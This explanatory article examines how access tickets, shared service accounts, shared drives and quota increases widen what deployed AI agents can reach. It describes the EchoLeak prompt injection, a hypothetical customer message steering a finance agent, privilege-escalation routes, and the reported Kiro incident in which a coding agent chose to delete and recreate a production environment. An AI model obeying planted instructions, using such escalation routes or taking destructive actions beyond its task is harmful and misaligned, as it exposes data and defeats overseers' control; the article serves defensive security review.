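# How routine IT requests widen what AI agents can reach, and what review they should get

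## What decides what a deployed AI agent can reach?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and using tools, with credentials that let it act on other systems. Companies use agents to look up records, write and test code, watch for intrusions and run parts of their own IT. The model picks the next step, but whether that step succeeds depends on the systems it touches, each of which has its own accounts and rules about who may do what. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that other software still has to authorise.

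People often change those rules, mostly through routine requests, which are requests for access or resources that an organisation handles as everyday IT work without a separate security assessment. For example, someone asks for access to a folder and an administrator grants it, or someone asks for a higher quota, the limit on how much of a resource an account may use or how fast.

### How a system decides

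Access control has two steps. Authentication establishes which account is making a request, usually by checking a password, key or token. Authorisation then determines whether that account may do what it requested, so an account can log in successfully and still be refused.

AWS's *How IAM works* describes how Amazon's cloud decides whether to allow a request. The system matches the credentials to a known account, then collects the details of the request: the action, the resource, the account, and circumstances such as the time and network address. It refuses the request unless a policy explicitly allows the action, and a single explicit denial overrides every policy that allows it. The details don't include the purpose of the request, so if an agent opens a customer's file to answer that customer, and later opens the same file because a stranger's email contained an instruction to do so,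 the system checks the same account, action and file both times.

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading a folder. Google Cloud administrators can grant permissions only in named bundles called roles. They can create a custom role with only the permissions they want, but custom roles take more upkeep than ready-made ones. They also choose whether a role applies to a single resource, such as a storage bucket, or to everything in the project that contains it. To find out which accounts can open a file, someone therefore has to read the access policies on the file's container and on every container above it.

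### From ticket to grant

Suppose a finance team wants its agent to read last year's invoices, which are stored in a Google Cloud bucket, and the company handles access requests the way the software firm GitLab does. Under GitLab's *Access Requests (AR) FAQs*, the person who wants access opens a ticket that names the system and the role. A manager approves it by adding a label, and the ticket then goes to a provisioner, the employee who administers that system. Some requests, such as adding a colleague to an email group, don't need a manager's approval unless the group also carries permissions in Google Cloud.

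Granting a role in Google Cloud means editing the policy attached to the resource, so the provisioner adds the agent's account and the role to the invoice bucket's policy. Once that change takes effect, the agent can read the invoices. The ticket is stored in a separate system, and Google Cloud checks only the policy when the agent requests access.

The agent keeps its access after the ticket closes. Evolveum's *Access Request Process*, written for identity-management software, counts a request as complete when all the tickets it generated have closed successfully, and the requester is then told that the access exists. GitLab also runs a job every Friday evening that closes access requests once they are 30 days old. Neither kind of closure changes the policy on the bucket. To remove the access, somebody has to notice that the agent no longer needs the invoices and then file another ticket,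 which GitLab's *Access Requests (ARs)* calls an Access Change Request. It is hard to say who has a reason to do this, whereas the finance team had a reason to file the first ticket.

The agent now has standing access, which lasts until someone removes it. Temporary access ends automatically, either after a set time or when the task is done. GitLab uses both. Staff who need the console of its production database request access through a different tool, and under GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow* those approvals expire after 12 hours unless the person renews them.

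The approver is supposed to compare the access requested with the need for it, which helps only to the extent that approvers reliably do so. An older version of GitLab's *Access Management Policy* required the manager and the system's administrator to compare the level of access requested with the stated reason, and to reject the ticket if the access went further than the reason justified. If they could not suggest a narrower alternative, they were to approve it anyway for the sake of the employee's productivity. They considered one request at a time, and separate periodic reviews covered the access the account already had. The current version still requires approval before the change and leaves the details to an internal handbook.

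### Whose account the agent uses

The invoice example did not specify which account the provisioner added to the policy. It could be an employee's, a shared one, or one that belongs only to the agent.

An agent that runs under an employee's own account can open whatever the employee can, including many things unrelated to its task, and the access log shows the employee's name. Delegation is narrower, because the employee signs in and the agent receives a token that carries only part of the employee's authority. *AI Identity* (2026) treats this delegated authority as something an agent can have in addition to its own identity. In a demonstration that the identity vendor Okta described in *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), the token named both the agent and the security analyst who started the session, so the log recorded both. The limits on such a token can still be coarse. Surapani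 and colleagues point out that a scope such as "email.send" does not specify a recipient or a task.

A service account is an account that software, not a person, uses to log in to other systems. When several programs share one, an agent that starts using it gets every permission that any of them has needed. The agent also tends to inherit the account's problems, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as long-lived credentials that developers created and left in configuration files, and standing permissions that nobody reviews. The log shows that the account acted, but not which program used it. GitLab's older policy told staff to create a new service account for each new automation instead of reusing the company's general bot account, partly because this makes it clearer what access to grant and revoke.

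An agent with its own account starts with no access and gains only what somebody grants it. An administrator can switch it off without breaking anything else. A separate account makes the agent's access easier to see but does not keep it small. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. The agent can then do more even though nobody has deployed new code, and they argue that each such addition should need a fresh approval.

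For how common each arrangement is, there is a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, which put its questions online in January 2026 and got 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how their organisations typically represent an agent when it acts:

| Identity | Share of respondents |
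|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174 percent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The largest category, workload identity, is the hardest to classify because it names a running process on a particular machine, which may be a single agent or an application containing several agents. The share of organisations that give at least some agents their own identity could therefore be higher than 36 percent.

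These figures count organisations rather than agents, so they don't support Baron's heading that most agents borrow an identity. A firm with one agent on a shared account and fifty on dedicated ones would tick both boxes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) reports that 68 percent of organisations cannot clearly distinguish what agents do from what people do. In the survey, 32 percent said they could do so "very clearly", and the 68 percent includes everyone who gave a weaker answer. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire, though the Alliance's analysts did the analysis.

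Even so, agents seem to borrow access routinely. Of the respondents, 33 percent said agents sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, and 19 percent said they often do. Only 18 percent said the agent's own permissions typically determine its access, while 23 percent named the permissions of the person making the request and 25 percent named preset rules or automation logic. Organisations also differ on who is responsible for agents' access. Security teams are the primary owner in 28 percent of organisations, developers in 21 percent and IT in 19 percent, while 9 percent have no clear owner.

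### Least privilege and permission creep

The usual standard for judging whether an agent has too much access is least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interfere with one another, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *least privilege* now explicitly includes processes that act on behalf of users, which describes agents well.

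It is hard to know in advance what access an agent will need. A payroll program takes the same steps every month, so an engineer can list what it needs, but an agent gets a goal and works out the steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that different routes to one goal can involve different resources, and that the plan is often incomplete when someone authorizes the agent to carry it out. Whoever sets up the account therefore has to guess, and granting extra access means fewer tickets later. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security* (1995) had already warned that delays in handling requests may lead people to ask for more access than they need, in case they need it later.

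An account can have too much access because it was given too much at the start or because its access grew over time. The second is called permission creep, and it happens because people add grants more often than they remove them. NIST used the name "authorization creep" for cases where employees changed jobs inside an organisation and kept the rights of their old position. NHIMG's industry glossary entry, *Permission Creep*, classes it as a failure over an account's lifetime rather than a mistake in setting the account up. Okta's *Privilege creep in NHIs and the principle of least privilege* uses a broader definition, which also covers broad access that developers granted at deployment and never cut back.

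Excess access granted at launch leaves different traces from creep, the access an agent accumulates later. An agent that received an administrator's role at launch and nothing since has no creep, so reviewing new requests, however carefully, won't uncover its excess access. An agent that began with one folder and has since collected forty approved grants has a history that anyone can read, and each grant may have been reasonable when somebody approved it. Recertification, a periodic review in which a manager or owner confirms or removes existing access, is meant to catch both. A borrowed account combines the two, because an agent that starts work today under a ten-year-old service account immediately receives all the access that account has accumulated.

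Seventy-four percent of Baron's respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, though most of them agreed only "somewhat". This figure reflects opinion and is not a measurement of unused access.

### Reach

An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or start, whether directly or through other accounts, credentials and agents. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish a permission, which is one allowed operation, from authority, which is all the resources an account may access and all the effects it may produce. Reach also includes anything the agent can do that nobody meant to allow.

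AWS describes changing a group's membership as an ordinary action for an authorised account, like launching a server. Suppose the IT department gives a helpdesk agent that permission so that it can put new employees into the right groups. If the agent can edit the payroll group, and no other rule prevents it, the agent can add its own account to that group and then read everyone's salary, even though its list of permissions never mentions payroll.

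An agent's list of permissions covers only what it can access now, not everything it could find a way to reach. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem with a user, O'Hara, and a file, X. To find out whether O'Hara has any way to get at the file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the file's access settings, whether he can change who may change them, and so on up. For an agent, one must also check what it could reach with any password in a file it can open, or through any other agent to which it can pass work.

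## How do service accounts and shared drives widen an agent's reach?

The quickest way to set up an agent is often to give it a service account that other software already uses or access to an existing shared drive. Either can give the agent access that nobody considered when they approved the request. With a service account, the agent gets the roles the account has accumulated. On a shared drive, employees often decide who can open a file, usually by clicking a share button, without filing a ticket.

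Companies routinely create an account when an employee joins, update it when the employee changes department and close it when the employee leaves. Google Cloud notes that a service account isn't associated with any particular employee, so these events don't prompt anyone to check it. Google advises managing the account together with the machine or application that uses it, and disabling the account as soon as that machine or application is retired.

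### Reusing an old account

Suppose the finance team in the invoice example already has a service account for its reporting software. The provisioner can give the agent that account's credentials and let the account read the invoice bucket, which is less work than creating and documenting a new account. But the agent can now do everything the reporting software can, and the reporting software can read the invoices. Nobody asked for either of these, and the ticket mentions only invoices.

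When an agent shares a service account with another program, any access granted to one also goes to the other. Google Cloud warns that the needs of applications sharing an account may diverge, so that administrators have to give the account access to more and more resources. Suppose the agent shares an account with reporting software that needs the customer database next year. A manager will approve the request as a reporting matter, perhaps without knowing that the agent exists, and the agent will be able to read the database as soon as the change takes effect.

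Reducing the account's access later is also hard. When the company retires the reporting software, staff may not know whether anything else still needs the account. Google has a tool that shows when an account last logged in, but the agent's own logins make the account look active. Another tool lists permissions that an account doesn't seem to use, which is more helpful here, but somebody still has to review the list and accept the risk that removing permissions will break the agent.

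In a July 2026 post on securing agents, Microsoft advises companies to create a dedicated identity for each agent instead of reusing a service account, and to record its purpose and a named owner. Baron's survey showed that many companies don't do this.

### Choosing a ready-made role

An agent with a new account doesn't inherit old access, but someone still has to choose the account's role. Google Cloud's broadest ready-made roles are its basic roles, such as Owner, Editor and Viewer. Google Cloud says these include thousands of permissions across all its services, and it tells customers not to grant them on live systems unless there is no alternative.

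People grant broad roles because they work the first time, while a narrow role that leaves out an operation makes the agent fail partway through a task. According to Microsoft, the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant an Owner or Admin role to unblock a pilot project and never narrow it once the workflow runs. By then, the team that asked for the role has little reason to revisit it, and narrowing it could break something.

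Sometimes a service account gets a broad role without anyone requesting it. When a customer first uses Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines, Google creates a default service account. A machine started without a named account can use this one automatically. Unless the customer had blocked it, Google used to give the default account the Editor role, which allows an account to read and modify everything in the project. An agent running on such a machine could therefore delete a database unrelated to its task.

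Google Cloud now blocks the automatic Editor grant by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024, though customers can turn the block off. De Burgh and Kapoor (2024) announced the change in *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers* and said it would not affect existing organisations. Older organisations can turn the block on themselves, but accounts that already have the Editor role keep it.

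Google made a second change in April 2026, to an account it uses to run internal processes on a customer's behalf. The account may have the Editor role in projects created before then, but it gets a narrower role in newer projects unless the customer enables a tool called Cloud Deployment Manager. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that the default account for agents deployed on Google's Vertex AI platform could read all the storage in the customer's project. Google recommends using a dedicated account instead.

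On AWS, by contrast, a program on a rented machine gets its permissions from a role that someone has to choose and attach when setting up the machine. The person or program attaching the role needs a specific permission called PassRole. Some AWS services create a role for their own use when nobody names one, but the customer's own program gets no access by default. Its access depends on how broad the attached role is.

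### From reading to fixing

An agent's job can also change after launch. In what Microsoft calls a common pattern, a team gives an agent a broad Reader role because it's quick and the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the agent needs permission to make changes. The team then grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role.

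Suppose an agent checks a company's cloud storage for folders that are open to the public. At first it lists them and an employee corrects the settings. After a few weeks the employee gets tired of this and asks for the agent to do it. The agent needs only one new permission, to change a folder's access settings. But the ready-made role that contains this permission may also allow the agent to delete the folder, and the team is likely to grant that role across the whole project, as it did with the Reader role.

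Someone who approves this request is probably thinking about letting the agent fix settings, not about how many folders it can reach. The agent's access to the whole project mattered less while it could only read, because a mistake would produce a wrong report, though the agent could still disclose what it read. Once the agent can write, a mistake can destroy data anywhere in the project.

Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and for making changes, an extra approval for deletions and exports, and a fresh approval whenever the workflow changes materially. It gives no figure for how often agents expand in this way, but the pattern is plausible because at each step the team has a working agent and a good reason to want slightly more from it.

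### Acting as another account

Some permissions let one account use another account's access. On Google Cloud this is called impersonation. The first account requests a short-lived token for the second and can then do whatever the second is allowed to do. Google recommends this for some designs. For example, if a program starts many background jobs that need different data, each job can have its own narrow account, and a supervising program can request a token for each job as it starts. This limits what each job can reach, but the supervising program can reach everything that any of the jobs can.

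The Service Account Token Creator role lets its holder impersonate other service accounts, but an approver can't tell from its name what those accounts can do. An administrator may grant the role for one account or, to avoid repeated requests, for a whole project. Google Cloud warns that someone who holds it for a whole project can impersonate every service account in that project and may gain access to resources in other projects. Some of the impersonated accounts may be able to impersonate still others.

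An agent can also reach beyond its own permissions by starting a machine. AWS gives the example of Alice, who has no permission to use its storage service. If she can pass a role that allows storage operations to another service, that service can carry them out for her. Suppose a software team asks for its coding agent to be able to start machines for test runs, and an administrator grants the permissions this requires, including PassRole. The agent can then start a machine, attach a role to it and run code there with all the role's permissions, including any the agent itself lacks.

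The agent's reach depends on which roles it may attach to a machine. An administrator can list the roles individually or enter an asterisk, which covers every role in the company's AWS account. The asterisk never needs updating, but AWS advises against it in most cases because it can let someone gain unintended privileges. Attaching a role leaves no log entry of its own, so an investigator has to find the entry for the machine's creation to see which role it received.

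On Google Cloud, any code on a machine with a service account attached can by default request tokens for that account from a local service called the metadata server. This includes code that runs under the operating system's least privileged user. If an administrator lets an agent log in to an existing server to read its error messages, and the server has a powerful account attached, the agent can also get a token for that account.

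The broadest access comes from domain-wide delegation, a setting in Google Workspace, Google's suite for email, calendars and documents. An administrator can use it to let a service account act as any user in the company, including the top administrators. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* notes that this bypasses users' consent. The administrator can limit the account to one kind of data, such as files, but not to particular employees. If a team asks for its agent to save documents in Google Drive and the administrator chooses this method, the agent can open everyone's files. Google suggests giving the service account access to a single shared drive instead when that is enough for the task.

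### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working with an engineer's permissions when AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they spend on Amazon's cloud, went down. Amazon employees and the company have given different accounts of what caused the outage.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarised a *Financial Times* report in February 2026 that drew on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro, the AWS tool, make certain changes, and it concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which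 AWS would normally require. One senior employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same trouble could have arisen with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it otherwise.

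The two sides also disagree about the other outage. Employees said it involved Q Developer, a different Amazon coding tool. Amazon's public reply calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder reports the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times*, that initially listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. According to CNBC, that reference was gone by the time of the meeting that staff had prepared the document for. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. These reports do not establish what happened in December.

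Amazon and the employees agree that the agent had the same access as the engineer using it, and that this was enough to take the service down. Amazon adds that the role was broader than anyone expected. Only the employees say that a second approval was missing, but Amazon later made peer review of production access mandatory, which is consistent with their account.

The remaining dispute is whether it mattered that an agent was involved. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. An engineer might not have done so, though, as the employees' account suggests that the agent picked a drastic solution to an ordinary problem. The agent's reach still came from the role, which made the deletion possible. Kiro's request for authorisation would have given little protection even if it was switched on, because it would have gone to the same engineer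 who didn't know how broad the role was.

Neither side has explained how the role became too broad. Someone may have set it up that way at the start, so the incident isn't clear evidence of permission creep. It better illustrates how an agent that borrows a person's access inherits any mistakes in that person's role.

### How files on a shared drive become open to many accounts

An account's access to files on a shared drive can grow without any change to the account. Most of the published guidance concerns SharePoint, the Microsoft product where many companies keep their files. A SharePoint site holds libraries of folders and files, which normally take their permissions from the site, so an agent that can read the site can also read whatever people add later. An employee who saves a salary review in a project folder gives the agent access to it, probably without thinking about agents.

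Someone can also break this inheritance by giving a folder its own permissions. Restricting the site may then leave the folder open. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes folders with a broader audience than the restricted library that contains them. An administrator has to check the folder to notice this, because the library's settings look correct.

Sharing a site with Microsoft 365's built-in group "Everyone except external users" opens it to the entire company in one step, including anyone who joins later. In *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, Minasyan (2025) lists this among the common causes of oversharing, by which he means that employees can open more than their jobs require. Other causes are sites whose privacy setting admits everyone in the organisation and default sharing options set to "everyone". He attributes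 most oversharing to such settings rather than to bad intentions.

An "Anyone" sharing link opens a file without a login, including for people outside the company, and an organisation-wide link opens it for anyone inside. An agent can only use a link it has come across, but people paste links into emails, chats and meeting notes, which agents can often read. According to Petri, many of these links never expire because nobody set up a rule to end them.

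Petri adds that employees who change jobs often keep access to their old department's files. If one of these employees later starts using an agent, the agent can read both departments' files from its first day.

Whether an agent can open files shared with the whole company depends on whose account it uses. Google Cloud doesn't count service accounts as members of a company's Workspace domain, so a file shared with the whole domain is open to every employee but not to an agent with its own service account. An agent that uses an employee's account, directly or through domain-wide delegation, can open it. An agent with a separate account therefore starts with access to fewer shared files, unless somebody adds it to the groups that staff belong to.

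### What changes when an agent searches

Most employees never open most of the files they have access to. To find a confidential spreadsheet on a forgotten site, a person has to know or guess that it exists, find the site and look through its folders. This difficulty partly protects the file, even though its permissions are wrong.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, removes much of that protection. It answers a user's questions by finding relevant material in the documents, emails and chats that the user is allowed to open. Microsoft says in its deployment guidance that Copilot brings up information users already have permission to access, so overly broad sharing can expose content to more people than intended. Petri gives the example of a finance analyst who has always had access to a spreadsheet of bonuses but never looked for it. When she asks Copilot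 to summarise pay trends, it shows her the bonuses.

The analyst already had permission to open the file, so showing it to her broke no access rule. But she can now find it without trying or even wanting to, because Copilot's search picks files by their relevance to the question. Confidential files are often the most relevant. A question about pay leads to payroll data, and a question about next year's plans may lead to a memo about layoffs.

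*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) cites a November 2024 news story about customers who discovered that Copilot could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's emails. In a survey by the software company ShareGate, reported in HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*, nearly one in three organisations using AI in Microsoft 365 said they had experienced a data exposure incident caused by AI. That figure depends on what each respondent counted as an incident.

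An agent with its own account can also reveal information from files that the person asking isn't allowed to open. Copilot searches with the permissions of the person who asks, so the analyst sees only what she could have opened herself. Suppose a company instead builds an agent that answers questions from all staff, and gives the agent's account access to every department's files so that it can answer well. The file system then checks the agent's permissions, not those of the person asking. Unless the company adds another check, a trainee can get answers drawn from the board's documents.

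Companies can let an agent search fewer files than an employee can open. Minasyan describes a setting, Restricted Content Discovery, that keeps an entire SharePoint site out of Copilot's and agents' searches while employees can still open its files. He also suggests starting with a trial on no more than 100 popular, low-risk sites. Microsoft's standard weekly risk assessment likewise covers the 100 most active sites. That is a sensible place to start, but forgotten files tend to be on sites that nobody visits. To find them, an administrator has to set up a custom assessment or use a separate tool for inactive sites.

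### How much do companies overshare?

The available measurements come from companies that sell tools for finding overshared files. These companies scan their customers' data, which surveys can't do, but the customers may not be typical, and the companies benefit from alarming results.

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) covers scans of customers in six industries from January to June 2025. On average, 57 percent of the records these organisations shared with all staff contained sensitive information. In financial services and healthcare, the share was around 70 percent. A file an agent opens from among those shared with all staff is therefore more likely than not to contain something sensitive, at least by the vendor's classification.

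The 57 percent is the share of files open to everyone that are sensitive, not the share of sensitive files that are open to everyone. Concentric AI itself confuses the two when it says that organisations in some industries shared more than half of their sensitive records with all staff. An earlier edition, covering more than 550 million records, comes closer to measuring the second share. *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* (Stone, 2025), a page on Concentric AI's website, reports that edition's findings that companies had overshared 16 percent of their business-critical data and that slightly over 3 percent of sensitive data was open to the whole organisation. The 3 percent and the 57 percent can both be true because they are shares of different totals.

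Three percent is still a lot of files. The same earlier edition put the average number of files at risk from oversharing at 802,000 per organisation. Of these, 83 percent were overshared with people or groups inside the company, where an employee's agent would be searching.

Concentric AI also recorded Copilot accessing almost three million sensitive records per customer in the first half of 2025, during slightly more than 3,000 interactions with users, or roughly a thousand records per interaction. Users don't read a thousand documents to get one answer, so presumably Copilot processed most of them while searching and never showed them to anyone. The figure is better evidence of how widely Copilot searches than of how much it disclosed.

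These averages are probably too high. Concentric AI removed outliers and excluded values below 1,000, assuming those customers had already fixed the problem. Leaving out the customers with the least exposure raises the average. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025), from another vendor, found exposed sensitive cloud data at 90 percent of 1,000 organisations. This suggests the problem is widespread, but the figure counts organisations, not files, so it doesn't show how much an agent at a typical company could find.

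### Passwords, keys and write access

A service account key is a file that lets software log in as the account, and Google Cloud points out that anyone who has the key can use it. Giving an agent read access to a folder that contains a key therefore lets the agent, in effect, do everything the account can do.

Keys end up in such places through ordinary carelessness. When someone creates a key in Google's web console, most browsers immediately save it in the computer's download folder, and a copy can remain there or in the recycle bin after the person moves the key, according to Google Cloud. If the company backs up employees' folders to a shared drive, the copy goes there too. Google Cloud's *Secure service account keys* lists such leaks as a risk but doesn't estimate how common they are. Since 2024, Google's defaults have prevented new organisations from creating these keys unless they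 make an exception. The defaults don't affect keys that older organisations have already issued, or passwords that people type into spreadsheets and setup notes.

Before approving read access to a folder, an administrator would need to know whether the folder contains credentials and what those credentials give access to. A ticket for "read access to the project drive" doesn't include that information, and the person who filed it probably doesn't have it.

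Write access lets an agent affect systems it can't access directly, because other people and programs act on what it writes. If an agent with no access to billing enters a wrong price in a shared price list, the billing software may still charge customers that price.

Permission to edit stored files can sometimes give an agent control over a machine. Google Cloud machines can run a script from a storage bucket each time they start, and the script can use whatever service account is attached to the machine. An agent that can edit the bucket can therefore change what the machine does with that account's access. Google's rule is that such storage must be at least as well secured as the account. But "write access to a storage bucket" looks like an ordinary request about files, and the reviewer would have to check how other teams use the bucket to learn that a machine runs a script from it.

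With language models, even plain text can have this effect. Petri describes EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot that security researchers disclosed. An attacker could hide instructions in an ordinary email or document. When the recipient asked Copilot to summarise it, Copilot could send sensitive data from the recipient's files to an address the attacker controlled. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, but models still receive instructions and information in the same text, so a document can influence any agent that reads it.

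A shared folder can pass malicious instructions from one agent to another. Suppose a helpdesk agent saves customers' messages in a folder, and a finance agent reads the folder each morning to look for refund requests. A customer who writes instructions into a message can try to steer the finance agent, which can open the payroll files. The administrator who gave the helpdesk agent write access to the folder approved it as a place to store messages, but that access also gave customers a way to reach the finance agent.

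## Is a quota increase a permission?

A quota limits how much an agent can do, and how fast, with the files and systems that service accounts and shared drives let it reach. An agent that keeps hitting its quota will keep failing at its task, so somebody eventually asks for a higher one. The increase adds nothing to the agent's list of permissions, and many organisations treat it as a matter of capacity and cost.

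### Limits on amount and limits on rate

Some quotas limit an amount, such as the number of virtual machines a project may have, while others limit a rate, such as the number of requests a program may send to a service each minute. Google Cloud calls these allocation quotas and rate quotas, and a third type limits how many long operations may run at once. An attempt to exceed a quota usually fails. Someone who has used up an allocation quota has to delete something before creating anything new, whereas a rate quota resets automatically at the end of the minute or day.

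Most Google Cloud quotas apply to a whole project, and all the applications in the project share them. Suppose a web team gets the quota raised to 200 machines for a product launch. Afterwards the team deletes its machines, but the quota stays at 200. An agent in the same project with permission to start machines can now start 200 of them, although the request had nothing to do with the agent.

### Who approves an increase

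The cloud provider decides whether to raise a quota. Unless the customer has added its own approval step, an employee with the right permission can send the request straight to the provider, and the customer's security team may never see it.

Automated systems at Google Cloud evaluate most requests based on whether the resources are available, how long the customer has used Google Cloud and other factors that Google keeps secret so that nobody can game them. Some requests go to human reviewers, who also follow set criteria but can consider a customer's circumstances. Google may ask for payment in advance. Google Cloud accepts up to 300 increase requests a day from a single project. On AWS, a person in the support department reviews requests that customers file by hand, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*.

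A provider can judge whether it has enough machines and whether the customer is likely to pay for them. It has little way of knowing what an agent is for, or whether the agent's account can open the customer database. Its approval is therefore very weak evidence that the increase is safe for the customer.

### Automatic increases

Both providers can now raise some quotas without anyone filing a request. AWS (2025) announced its opt-in version in November 2025. AWS monitors the customer's usage of each quota and submits a request for an increase when usage passes 80 percent, and again at 95 percent. The automated process that decides these requests handles only some quotas, may apply stricter criteria than a human reviewer, and gives no reasons when it refuses. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* tells customers who are refused to file a manual request, which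 support engineers may still approve.

The feature may not be reliable yet. cloudonaut's *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?* describes a test in which the author deliberately used up a quota of 50 programming interfaces and AWS did not raise it.

Google's equivalent is the quota adjuster. According to Google Cloud, the adjuster checks whether peak usage has come close to a quota and, if so, tries to raise the quota, typically by 10 to 20 percent, but never lowers one. The quotas it covers include processors, the graphics chips (GPUs) that run AI models, requests to Google's own AI models, and how many times a minute a program may read from Google Sheets. It is available only to projects with enough past usage to base predictions on. When Google adds support for more quotas, the adjuster covers them automatically, so if a company turned it on to keep a website running, it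 may later raise limits that nobody at the company had considered. Customers can prevent increases to a particular quota by setting their own cap, and they can set up an alert for every adjustment.

With both systems, usage triggers the increase. An agent that reads spreadsheets at close to the permitted rate can therefore cause Google to raise that rate, whether it is reading them for its task or because of a malicious instruction in an email. The increases are small but compound. Going from 100 requests a minute to 5,000 takes 22 increases of 20 percent, or 42 of 10 percent. Google may refuse at some point, but it would do so because of limits on its own capacity or on what it allows a project, without considering the reason for the extra reading.

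Spending limits can rise in the same way. Google sorts customers of its Gemini API, through which programs use its AI models, into tiers with different monthly caps:

| Tier | To qualify | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link an active billing account | $250 |
| 2 | Pay $100, and wait 3 days from the first payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | Pay $1,000, and wait 30 days from the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

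Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that customers move up a tier automatically as their usage grows and their payment history matures. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker found a program that Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had put online months earlier, and sent more than 60,000 requests through it. Once the charges passed $1,000, Google moved Davies to the next tier, which raised his cap from $2,000 to at least $20,000. His bill came to about $18,400. He had set a budget of about $7, but this only produced an alert, which he saw the next morning. Google appears to have waived the charge. No agent was involved, but an agent stuck in a loop could have had the same effect, because Google's system raised the cap in response to the spending, without any information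 about who was behind it.

### The case for capacity planning

AWS treats quotas as a question of reliability in its advice to customers. *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* lists failing to adjust quotas to a program's needs as a common mistake, and gives fewer errors and easier disaster recovery as the benefits of automating increases. AWS also says that it keeps quotas to guarantee that resources are available, and that raising one costs nothing until the customer uses more.

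It is reasonable to say that a quota increase is not a permission. If an agent can't open the payroll files at 100 requests a minute, it can't open them at 5,000 either. Providers set quotas largely to stop one customer from overloading a shared service, so the default quota isn't an estimate of how much damage a customer could tolerate. A security review of every increase would also slow down teams that need capacity urgently, such as one whose website is failing under a sudden rise in visitors.

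A quota increase normally isn't a permission, because it doesn't let the account perform any new operation. The exception is a quota of zero. If an account has permission to start GPU machines but its GPU quota is zero, it can't start any, so raising the quota to one has the same practical effect as granting the permission.

The right to change quotas, however, is an ordinary permission that an administrator can grant or refuse. On Google Cloud, an account needs the cloudquotas.quotas.update permission to turn on the quota adjuster. A company might well give this permission to an agent that manages its servers, since fixing quota shortages is part of such an agent's job. The agent could then turn on automatic increases for the whole project.

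### How a quota limits the damage

Suppose an agent's account can read a database of a million customer records, and each request returns one record. Copying the whole database takes about seven days at 100 requests a minute, but only 3 hours and 20 minutes at 5,000 requests a minute.

The difference matters if somebody is likely to notice. Suppose the company's staff would spot the unusual reading and shut the agent down after eight hours. At the lower rate, the agent would have copied 48,000 records by then, just under 5 percent of the database. At the higher rate, it would have copied the whole database more than four and a half hours before the shutdown. The agent's permissions and the staff's response time are the same in both cases.

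This protection is easy to lose. Rate quotas often count requests, and many services can return a large batch of records per request. With batches of a thousand, the agent could copy the whole database in ten minutes at the lower rate. Even at one record per request, it could finish in a week if nobody is monitoring the database.

A quota on amount works similarly, except that it limits how much an account can start and how much that can cost. An agent allowed to run ten machines can waste money on all ten until somebody stops it.

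As the capacity planners say, a quota increase gives an agent access to nothing new, but it lets the agent read, change or start more before anyone reacts. How much this matters depends on the permissions the account already has. Raising the rate for an agent that reads public web pages is close to harmless, apart from the cost. The same increase for an agent that reads medical records could turn a leak of a few records into a leak of all of them, and the two requests may look identical to the provider that approves them.

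### Attackers who ask for more

Criminals who break into cloud accounts evidently value higher quotas. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. Technique T1578.005, in MITRE's *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2023), covers attackers who change the settings that limit a victim's computing resources, including by requesting more quota. With a higher quota, they can run their own machines without raising suspicion by using up the victim's existing quota. MITRE advises companies to restrict who can request increases and to check regularly who holds that permission.

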